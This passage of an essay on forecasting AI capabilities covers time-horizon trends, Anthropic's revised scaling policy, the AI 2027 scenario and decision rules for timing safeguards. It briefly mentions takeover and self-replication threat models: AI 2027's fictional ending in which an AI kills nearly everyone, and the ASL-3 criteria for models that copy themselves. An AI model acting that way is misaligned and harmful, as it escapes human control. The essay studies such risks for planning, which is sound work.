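Her January range is a 60 percent interval, so α is 0.4 and each hour by which the outcome falls outside the range adds five points to the score. The range scores 25, its width, if the outcome is 40 hours, and 25 + 5 × 60 = 325 if it is 100 hours. If the work-week figure is right, the January range barely included the outcome, and the March correction went too far. Other estimates of the same frontier are higher. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a critic of such extrapolations,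 cites one based on the Epoch Capabilities Index that gives 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for September 1. The 50 percent horizon would be longer. A time-horizon forecast therefore has to specify the task suite as well as the date, or people may still disagree about the answer after the date has passed.

### Predicting scores from scale

Developers can also forecast a large model's performance from smaller models before they finish training it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the pass rate on part of a programming test from runs that used at most a thousandth. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse.

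Forecasts of average performance across many tasks have been more accurate than forecasts for individual tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen tested extrapolations over a tenfold increase in compute, using published models. The average error was 6 percentage points for overall performance on a broad group of tasks and 18 percentage points for individual tasks, whose errors cancel out when averaged together. A capability threshold usually concerns something closer to an individual task than to a broad average.

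In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict models' general ability ratings, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They cautioned that this might be too conservative because it left out gains from letting models think for longer. The best published score at the start of 2026 was about 81 percent, somewhat below the forecast.

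More historical data would help forecasters less than one might hope. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and turned into an audit of the data. Few records link a model's compute to its capabilities, revised benchmarks do not always keep the same scale, and many observations depend on a handful of sources. Ten data points may therefore contain much less information than ten independent measurements.

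### Recent surprises in both directions

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Whether this very large rise counts as a forecasting error depends on what forecasters had predicted. The estimated frontier also depends heavily on the date of a single release. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent, so someone who tracked only those two would have put the frontier at about half of Fable 5.2's score.

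In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a clearer departure from trend, and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in exploiting software flaws. A developer that had timed a twelve-month security project to finish on the date the trend predicted would have had about seven months of work left when that ability arrived.

On the other side, OpenAI's chief scientist said in spring 2026 that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow". His remark deserves weight because he can see models that the public cannot. But nobody can score it for accuracy, because it doesn't include what he had expected or when. It may mean only that his expectations were very high.

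In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than in the fast scenario.

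On balance, the resolved benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, and their ranges were too narrow on the fast side. Since 2025, when many forecasters began to take faster growth seriously, the errors have been smaller and have gone in both directions. This record is a reason to extend the fast end of a range beyond what experts first suggest, but not to assume that the latest acceleration will continue, since the 89-day trend overshot.

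### From a benchmark to a dangerous ability

A developer needs to know when a model will gain a dangerous ability, but even a perfect forecast of time horizons only predicts when models will reach a benchmark result. Suppose the danger begins at some unknown horizon between 40 and 400 hours. That tenfold range spans 3.3 doublings. Even if the developer knows the future trend exactly, it is uncertain by a year about when the danger arrives if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by almost two years if it doubles every seven months.

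Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has a unit that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour, so much of the growth between them was in this easy range. The doubling did not slow down afterwards, even though further progress was harder.

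Work inside AI companies provides a further check, and agents do much less well there than the benchmark suggests. In November OpenAI published data on its own research tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google for the same models, and that the AI 2027 scenario is further off still. He discusses objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks may be impossible. These could shrink the gap but probably would not close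 it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though two of them top its capabilities index. METR's latest tests suggest that judgement is one weakness. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

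Forecasts based on benchmark trends need different adjustments for different dangerous abilities. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can test whether a software exploit works. Hacking ability may therefore keep up with the benchmark trend or run ahead of it, as it did with Mythos Preview. Even there, Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Biological work takes weeks in a laboratory and gives ambiguous results, so benchmark progress could overstate how much a model helps. A single forecast of general ability therefore cannot give the right date for both hacking and biological abilities.

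How reliable a model must be to be dangerous also depends on who is using it. A model may be too unreliable for a company that needs work done right nearly every time, yet still be useful to an attacker who can retry easily, can see whether an attempt worked, and needs only one success. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89 percent of the time. Retrying helps less than this in practice because real attempts are not independent. GPT-5, for example, failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

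## What goes wrong when one forecast anchors a commitment?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers. For *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 percent when it landed on 65. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

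Anchoring affects ranges too. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that someone choosing the high end of a range naturally starts from a best guess and adjusts upward, usually not far enough. A developer that builds its bracket outward from a point forecast will therefore tend to make the bracket too narrow.

Publishing a commitment gives people further reasons to stay near the first guess. A company that has announced a plan, hired staff for it and won its board's approval can't easily change it, and any change may look like a retreat. If the forecast behind the plan is wrong, several things can happen:

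- The dangerous model comes early, and the safeguards are late.
- The safeguards come into force too early. The company has then warned of a danger it can't demonstrate, and people may take its next warning less seriously.
- The developer forecasts one quantity well, but the plan depends more on another, such as what governments do.
- The future in which the promise made sense never comes, and the developer drops the promise.

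Anthropic has run into most of these problems since 2023, and it rewrote its policy partly to avoid the first.

### What Anthropic expected in 2023

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

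In the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

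When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it explained what it had originally hoped the policy would achieve and how much of that had happened.

| Hope in 2023 | Anthropic's account in 2026 | What version 3.0 does |
|---|---|---|
| The policy pushes staff to build safeguards | It did, most clearly with the misuse filters | Keeps the ASL-3 protections and adds a public roadmap of safety goals |
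| Other companies adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months, and some governments now require safety frameworks | Adds a promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable |
| Crossing a threshold persuades companies and governments to act | Tests could not settle whether models had crossed | Replaces the promise of set safeguards at each future level with regular reports on overall risk |
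| Governments help with safeguards that no company can achieve alone | Government action was slow, and policy shifted toward competitiveness and growth | Recommends these safeguards for the whole industry |

Anthropic forecast capability quite well. In September 2023 it expected that the ASL-3 requirements might become a binding constraint "in the next year or two", and it activated ASL-3 protections 20 months later, in May 2025. It was wrong about what would happen once a model came near the threshold.

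Biology is the clearest example. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had introduced safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

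At least one of the original thresholds was too low. Under the 2023 policy, a model that succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to autonomous replication would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level did not justify them, and changed the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. If a model had crossed it a year earlier, the company would have had to impose expensive safeguards against a danger it later judged absent.

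### Which promises changed

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, which became broader in 2024. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

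Anthropic went further in version 3.0 by separating what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. According to GovAI, this changed the baseline from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others had none to weaker safeguards that it adds to if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

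The promises about future security changed most. Protecting model weights against theft by states, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had in place.

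Anthropic had already withdrawn, with less notice, its 2023 promise to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. It did so in March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels.

### The defence and the criticism

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is much franker than the company's announcement. He thinks a rigid commitment is worth making only if one can anticipate the future well enough to choose the right commitment, and that anticipating the future this well is harder than he had believed.

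Karnofsky's main evidence is how differently the ASL-3 and ASL-4 safeguards affected Anthropic's staff. The ASL-3 goal of making misuse filters hard to get around was ambitious but achievable, and people across the company worked together on it. The ASL-4 goals were widely understood to include security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. The urgency disappeared, and staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not arrive soon.

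Karnofsky also says the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But such pressure is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, because a negative test result becomes harder to trust as the consequences of a positive one get worse for the developer.

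Anthropic's policy also led it to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this took attention away from many small, unexciting improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. He partly blames himself because he had emphasised weight security.

He expects that a unilateral pause would usually backfire. For a long period, a company may be unable to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. If it paused then, it would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

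GovAI's analysts were critical of the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They agree that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. But they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since a publicly announced pause would attract far more attention than a report of high risk. GovAI suggests some promises that Anthropic could still have made on its own without much burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. It also says that a company which thinks only regulation can solve the problem should lobby for regulation harder than Anthropic has.

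For others the main issue is trust. Mowshowitz subtitled part of his response *A Matter of Trust*, and his list of abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he had always said such policies depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. The commenter answered that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. He also objected to Karnofsky that if the promise had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in complaints of a broken promise, but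 was surprised that people gave so few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

The objection about what the policy could have said is hard to answer because Anthropic had described the policy as unilateral, and the exception in the 2023 text covered only an extreme emergency.

### Was it a bad forecast?

Some of the change does come from failed forecasts. Karnofsky concedes that METR's original description of such policies, which he helped to develop, overestimated how much the world would learn from capability tests. He thinks it probably also overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. The first policies appeared in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, and he notes that extrapolating from that year would have predicted a very different 2026. This is close to anchoring in the original sense,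 with an unusually hopeful year as the starting point.

But better forecasts were available. Karnofsky writes that he already considered state-proof security unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, and had expected companies to "figure something out". The commenter who complained of broken assurances says he had repeatedly warned that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. Another forum comment, posted on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* before Meta and xAI had published safety policies, predicted that Anthropic would behave much less cautiously than many of its employees believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, also said he had been right to call the policy empty, though a commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked where he had said so in advance.

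Anthropic itself puts competition first among its reasons for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.0, the company argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. So the new policy also rests on a forecast, this time about competitors.

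Anthropic also changed its standard for acceptable risk, which a forecasting error cannot explain. A footnote in the 2023 policy says that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under version 3.0, the company may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, if it explains this and its board approves. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", and chose goals that Anthropic could achieve, whereas the older goals came from asking what would make the risk low.

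On balance, bad forecasts explain why the thresholds failed to persuade anyone, but competition and the new standard better explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Karnofsky says the poor outlook for regulation was already known and did not prompt the revision.

Bracketing scenarios would mainly have made Anthropic's commitment more honest. Karnofsky recalls considering two political scenarios in 2023. Company policies would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, but might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. Had Anthropic written down what it would do in the weak case, it would probably have made a conditional promise from the start. That promise might have motivated staff less, but perhaps not by much. Karnofsky believes most of the old policy's influence came from everyone knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, rather than from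 the threat of a pause. He is defending his own rewrite of the policy, so his view deserves some caution.

Events in November complicate the argument about competition. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and its chief executive called for slowing the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also describes a delay to training. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

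The six-week delay shows that competition left room for a short pause, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky, who feared a pause of years. The company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

A forecast can become an anchor even when the forecasters never meant it as a deadline. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and then improve themselves until they surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. In the ending its authors considered more likely, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. They called the scenario their best guess and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

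In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explains that the timeline in *AI 2027* was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. That median had moved somewhat later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so they largely left the timeline alone. All the authors still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years.

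The authors added a note on November 22, 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when such AI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The most likely year can come well before the median because progress can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today. Suppose that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail. If m is the median and σ the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

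most likely waiting time = m × e^(−σ²)

and the probability that the event has happened by then is Φ(−σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Take an invented forecast from April 2025 with a median of four years and σ = 0.7. The median date is April 2029, but the most likely date is September 2027, and the chance of arrival by then is only 24 percent. The middle 80 percent of the distribution runs from late 2026 to early 2035.

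Someone who mistook the forecast's most likely date for its median would think superhuman AI had a one in two chance of arriving by September 2027, when the forecast probability was about one in four. If 2027 passed without superhuman AI, they might conclude that the forecast had failed, although the forecast probability of that outcome was about 70 percent. A developer could sensibly use the most likely date as the fast scenario in its bracket, as long as it did not mistake that date for the median.

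The misreadings continued into 2026. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) in response to news articles about their revised forecasts. The paper showed that their estimates had shifted gradually. They also changed the default settings of their public forecasting model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

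Their forecasts soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence.

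A developer that had tied a deadline to Kokotajlo's median would have had to bring that deadline forward by more than a year within a single quarter. If its safeguards took twelve months to build, the deadline would have moved by more than the time needed to build them. The old and new medians would both fit easily inside a range as wide as the one in the invented example.

### The case for one detailed scenario

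AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that a single concrete story exposes mistakes that people can overlook in a vague range. It proposes that anyone recommending a policy should write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own interest.

The project team found a gap in its plans while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform human programmers. The team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. It added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology to the scenario, and changed its policy priorities to match. A forecast that the two countries would agree "sometime between 2027 and 2032"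 would not have revealed the problem.

Even failing to write a scenario can be informative. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took more than a few months, but had trouble finding one whose geopolitics seemed realistic. The hopeful ending they published relies on a fair amount of luck.

The AI Futures Project says anchoring is perhaps the biggest drawback of a detailed scenario. People rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and writing a story makes its events very easy to imagine. A story also can't show how confident its writers are in each part. For instance, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the specific goals the AI has in *AI 2027*.

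Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, yet over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 percent. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises. The project advises writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and preferring policies that would work in many of them.

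Anthropic's 2023 policy would have been a good candidate for this exercise. Suppose someone at the company had written a scenario in which a model seems to reach the ASL-4 threshold and Anthropic pauses. Its competitors keep developing their models, the test results are too ambiguous to persuade any government to act, and the security measures that would end the pause are years away. The writer would have had to decide whether Anthropic would wait that long, or make the promise conditional. Considering a wider range of arrival dates for the model would not have exposed this problem, because it is the same whether the model arrives in 2025 or 2030.

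## How does a range of scenarios become a decision?

A developer with a bracket of scenarios still has to choose a single date by which its safeguards must be ready. The right date depends on what the developer loses by being early or late, and on whether it trusts any probabilities assigned to the scenarios.

Suppose a developer forecasts that its models could reach a threshold in 6 months (10th percentile), 14 months (median) or 36 months (90th percentile). Each month that the safeguards are ready before the threshold is reached costs one unit, mainly for staff and equipment. Each month that they are late counts as a loss of nine units. All of these numbers are invented.

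If the developer plans on the median, it will be ready in month 14. This is the right date if being a month early is as bad as being a month late, but here one mistake is worse than the other, and planning on the median gives the developer an even chance of making it.

### The quantile rule

Imagine the developer is considering whether to be ready a month later than planned. If the threshold hasn't arrived by then, the delay saves one month of early costs. If it has, the delay adds one month of late costs. Let F(t) be the probability that the threshold arrives by month t. Waiting pays as long as

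C_early × (1 − F(t)) > C_late × F(t)

The best date is the one at which the two sides are equal, which gives

F(t) = C_early / (C_early + C_late)

With costs of one and nine, F(t) = 1/10, so the developer should be ready at the 10th percentile, in month 6. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many customers will come.

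For this calculation, the developer needs only one point on the distribution, the chance of arrival in the next few months. It can focus on estimating that and ignore debate over whether the slow scenario is three years away or thirty.

### Minimax regret

If the developer doesn't trust its probabilities, it can use minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is how much worse a plan turns out than the plan that was best in hindsight. The developer chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

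In hindsight, the best plan is always to be ready exactly when the threshold arrives, which costs nothing here. If the developer is ready in month t, its largest regret is therefore either 9 × (t − 6), if the threshold arrives in month 6, or 36 − t, if it arrives in month 36. A later date raises the first and lowers the second, so the largest regret is smallest when they are equal:

t = (9 × 6 + 1 × 36) / 10 = 9 months

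The table compares the three dates. For the last column, the arrival date follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 14 months and σ = 0.7, which roughly matches the developer's three percentiles.

| Ready in | Cost if the threshold arrives in month 6 | Month 14 | Month 36 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 (quantile rule) | 0 | 8 | 30 | 14 |
| Month 9 (minimax regret) | 27 | 5 | 27 | 16 |
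| Month 14 (median) | 72 | 0 | 22 | 31 |

Planning on the median leads to more than twice the average loss of following the quantile rule. Minimax regret leads to only slightly more average loss than the quantile rule, and its worst outcome is slightly better.

Minimax regret takes no probabilities as input, but a developer that follows it acts as if every date from month 6 to month 36 were equally likely. Its answer lies one tenth of the way across the bracket, and the quantile rule would give the same answer under that forecast.

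### How much do the answers move?

The next table uses different values for the cost ratio and the slow end of the bracket. The quantile dates come from the same lognormal distribution and are rounded to whole months.

| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Quantile rule | Minimax regret, bracket 6 to 36 | Minimax regret, bracket 6 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Month 14 | Month 21 | Month 33 |
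| 3x | Month 9 | Month 13.5 | Month 19.5 |
| 9x | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 11.4 |
| 19x | Month 4 | Month 7.5 | Month 8.7 |
| 99x | Month 3 | Month 6.3 | Month 6.5 |

Moving the slow end from 36 months to 60 delays the minimax regret date by over two months at the 9x ratio, even though a fast arrival is as likely and as harmful as before. If the slow end were month 86, minimax regret would give month 14, the same as planning on the median. A developer that wanted to put off the work could add one very slow scenario. If the bracket includes "never", the possible regret from being early has no limit and the rule no longer works.

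The remedy is to cap the cost of being early at a realistic level. If the developer could suspend its safeguards after twelve months at no further cost, its regret from being early could never exceed 12. Setting 9 × (t − 6) equal to 12 gives month 7.3, no matter how late the slow end of the range is.

The cost ratio also depends on whose losses count. When safeguards are late, a developer that holds its model back loses revenue, but if it releases the model anyway, the public bears much of the risk. A developer that counts only its own losses might put the ratio at 3x when the public would put it at 9x, and so aim for month 9 instead of month 6.

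Lateness may not cost a steady amount per month either. Suppose thieves steal the model's weights as soon as the threshold arrives without protection in place, and this does damage worth K units however late the safeguards are. Then the best date satisfies

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = C_early / K

where f is the probability density of the arrival date. The left side is the hazard rate, the chance per month that the threshold arrives now, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If K is 100 early months, the developer should be ready when the hazard rate reaches 1 percent a month, which under the lognormal forecast is in about month 2.4.

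All of the quantile dates depend on the early tail of the forecast, for which there is usually the least evidence. The *AI 2027* forecasters were surprised by an early result in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's report on Anthropic's pace that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 percent. The 1.7 is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and one unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecast. But superforecasters had also given low probabilities to the benchmark results that arrived early. A developer should therefore be wary of treating month 6 as the 10th percentile. If the chance of arrival by then is really 25 percent, the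 developer needs to be ready sooner.

### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method that the three RAND researchers developed for problems with what they called deep uncertainty. In these problems, the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities, how the system works or the value of the outcomes. The method is now known as robust decision making.

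Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then look for what the futures where it fails have in common. They change the plan to deal with that weakness and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in nearly all the futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them. Bank stress tests and nuclear safety analysis often use a simpler form of this method, in which experts choose the bad scenarios in advance.

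In a 2010 paper, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall declined sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Knowing this was more useful to the agency than a forecast of average rainfall, because it could watch for those conditions and look for measures that would help in them.

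The developer could do the same. Suppose the threshold may arrive in any third month from 3 to 36, and the safeguards may be finished on time, three months late or six months late. That makes 36 futures. If the plan fails whenever the safeguards are more than three months behind the threshold, the results are:

| Planned date | Futures in which the plan fails |
|---|---|
| Month 6 | 3 of 36 |
| Month 9 | 6 of 36 |
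| Month 14 | 12 of 36 |

The month-6 plan fails only when the threshold is reached by month 6 and the work overruns. The developer may not be able to aim for an earlier date, but it can prepare a fallback for this combination, such as a promise to hold the model back or offer it only to a few vetted customers. Neither formula would have led to a fallback, because each produces only a date.

The counts are not probabilities. If the analyst added arrivals in every third month from 39 to 72, the month-14 plan would fail in 12 of 72 futures and look twice as safe, though the danger would be the same.

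Someone still has to judge whether the failures are likely enough to matter. Robust decision making leaves this judgment until last, when it is usually easier to make. Suppose the options are to be ready in month 6 or month 14, and the threshold will arrive in either month 6 or month 36. If p is the chance of the early arrival, the average losses are 30 × (1 − p) for the month-6 plan and 72p + 22 × (1 − p) for the month-14 plan. These are equal at p = 10 percent, and the month-6 plan is better when p is higher. Two executives who put p at 15 and 40 percent can therefore agree on month 6 without agreeing on p. If their estimates were 5 and 20 percent, they would favor different plans and would have to settle their disagreement about p first.

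### Adaptive plans and signposts

The developer can leave some decisions for later. In an adaptive plan, it takes some steps now, prepares others, and decides in advance which observations, called signposts, will trigger the next step.

*Thames Estuary 2100* (2012), the British Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from tidal floods, assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but the planners chose measures that they could extend if it rose by as much as 2.7 metres. They could raise the river walls, improve the Thames Barrier or build a new one downstream. For each measure, they estimated the water level at which London would need it, then worked out how early they would have to start building. The first steps were the same in every scenario, so they did not have to choose between scenarios in 2012.

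The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and development on the floodplain, and reviews the plan regularly. The 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising defences upriver of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also calls for a decision by 2040 on what will protect London from 2070, which leaves thirty years for planning and construction.

Such a plan could cost the developer less than a fixed date. Suppose its safeguards take two months of cheap design work and two months of expensive construction. The developer does the design work now and starts building when a signpost appears, normally four months before the threshold. The safeguards are then ready two months early in the fast, middle and slow scenarios, at a cost of two units plus the design work. The best fixed date costs about 14 units on average. If the developer misses the signpost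 and notices only when the threshold arrives, the safeguards are two months late and the cost is 18 units. Excluding design work, the adaptive plan still costs less on average unless the signpost fails about three times in four or more.

That estimate assumes that the developer notices when the threshold is crossed, which may be optimistic. A tide gauge can measure the sea to within a few millimetres, and the sea rises slowly. AI tests are much less precise. For example, if a developer had chosen a time horizon of 24 hours as its signpost, the wide interval that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 would have left it unsure whether the model had reached that threshold. An AI developer should therefore use several signposts and act on the first to appear, even though this will cause some false alarms. It also needs a default in case its tests stop giving clear results, such as starting construction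 on a fixed date.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Climate scientists argued in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios of future emissions. The team that wrote them, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, had deliberately given no probabilities and treated all the scenarios as equally sound. The IPCC then used the scenarios to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

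The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely the harmful outcomes are, and that if experts won't estimate this, users will guess with less knowledge. Such guesses can differ even when they start from the same IPCC range of 1.4 to 5.8°C. A reader who considers every value in the range equally likely will put the chance of more than 5°C at 18 percent, while one who takes the range as the middle 95 percent of a bell curve will put it at 11 percent.

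Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which are impossible for the twenty-first century because it happens only once. They added that emissions also depend on what people choose to do, including how they respond to the scenarios. They feared that invented probabilities would hide the uncertainty and give a false impression of expertise.

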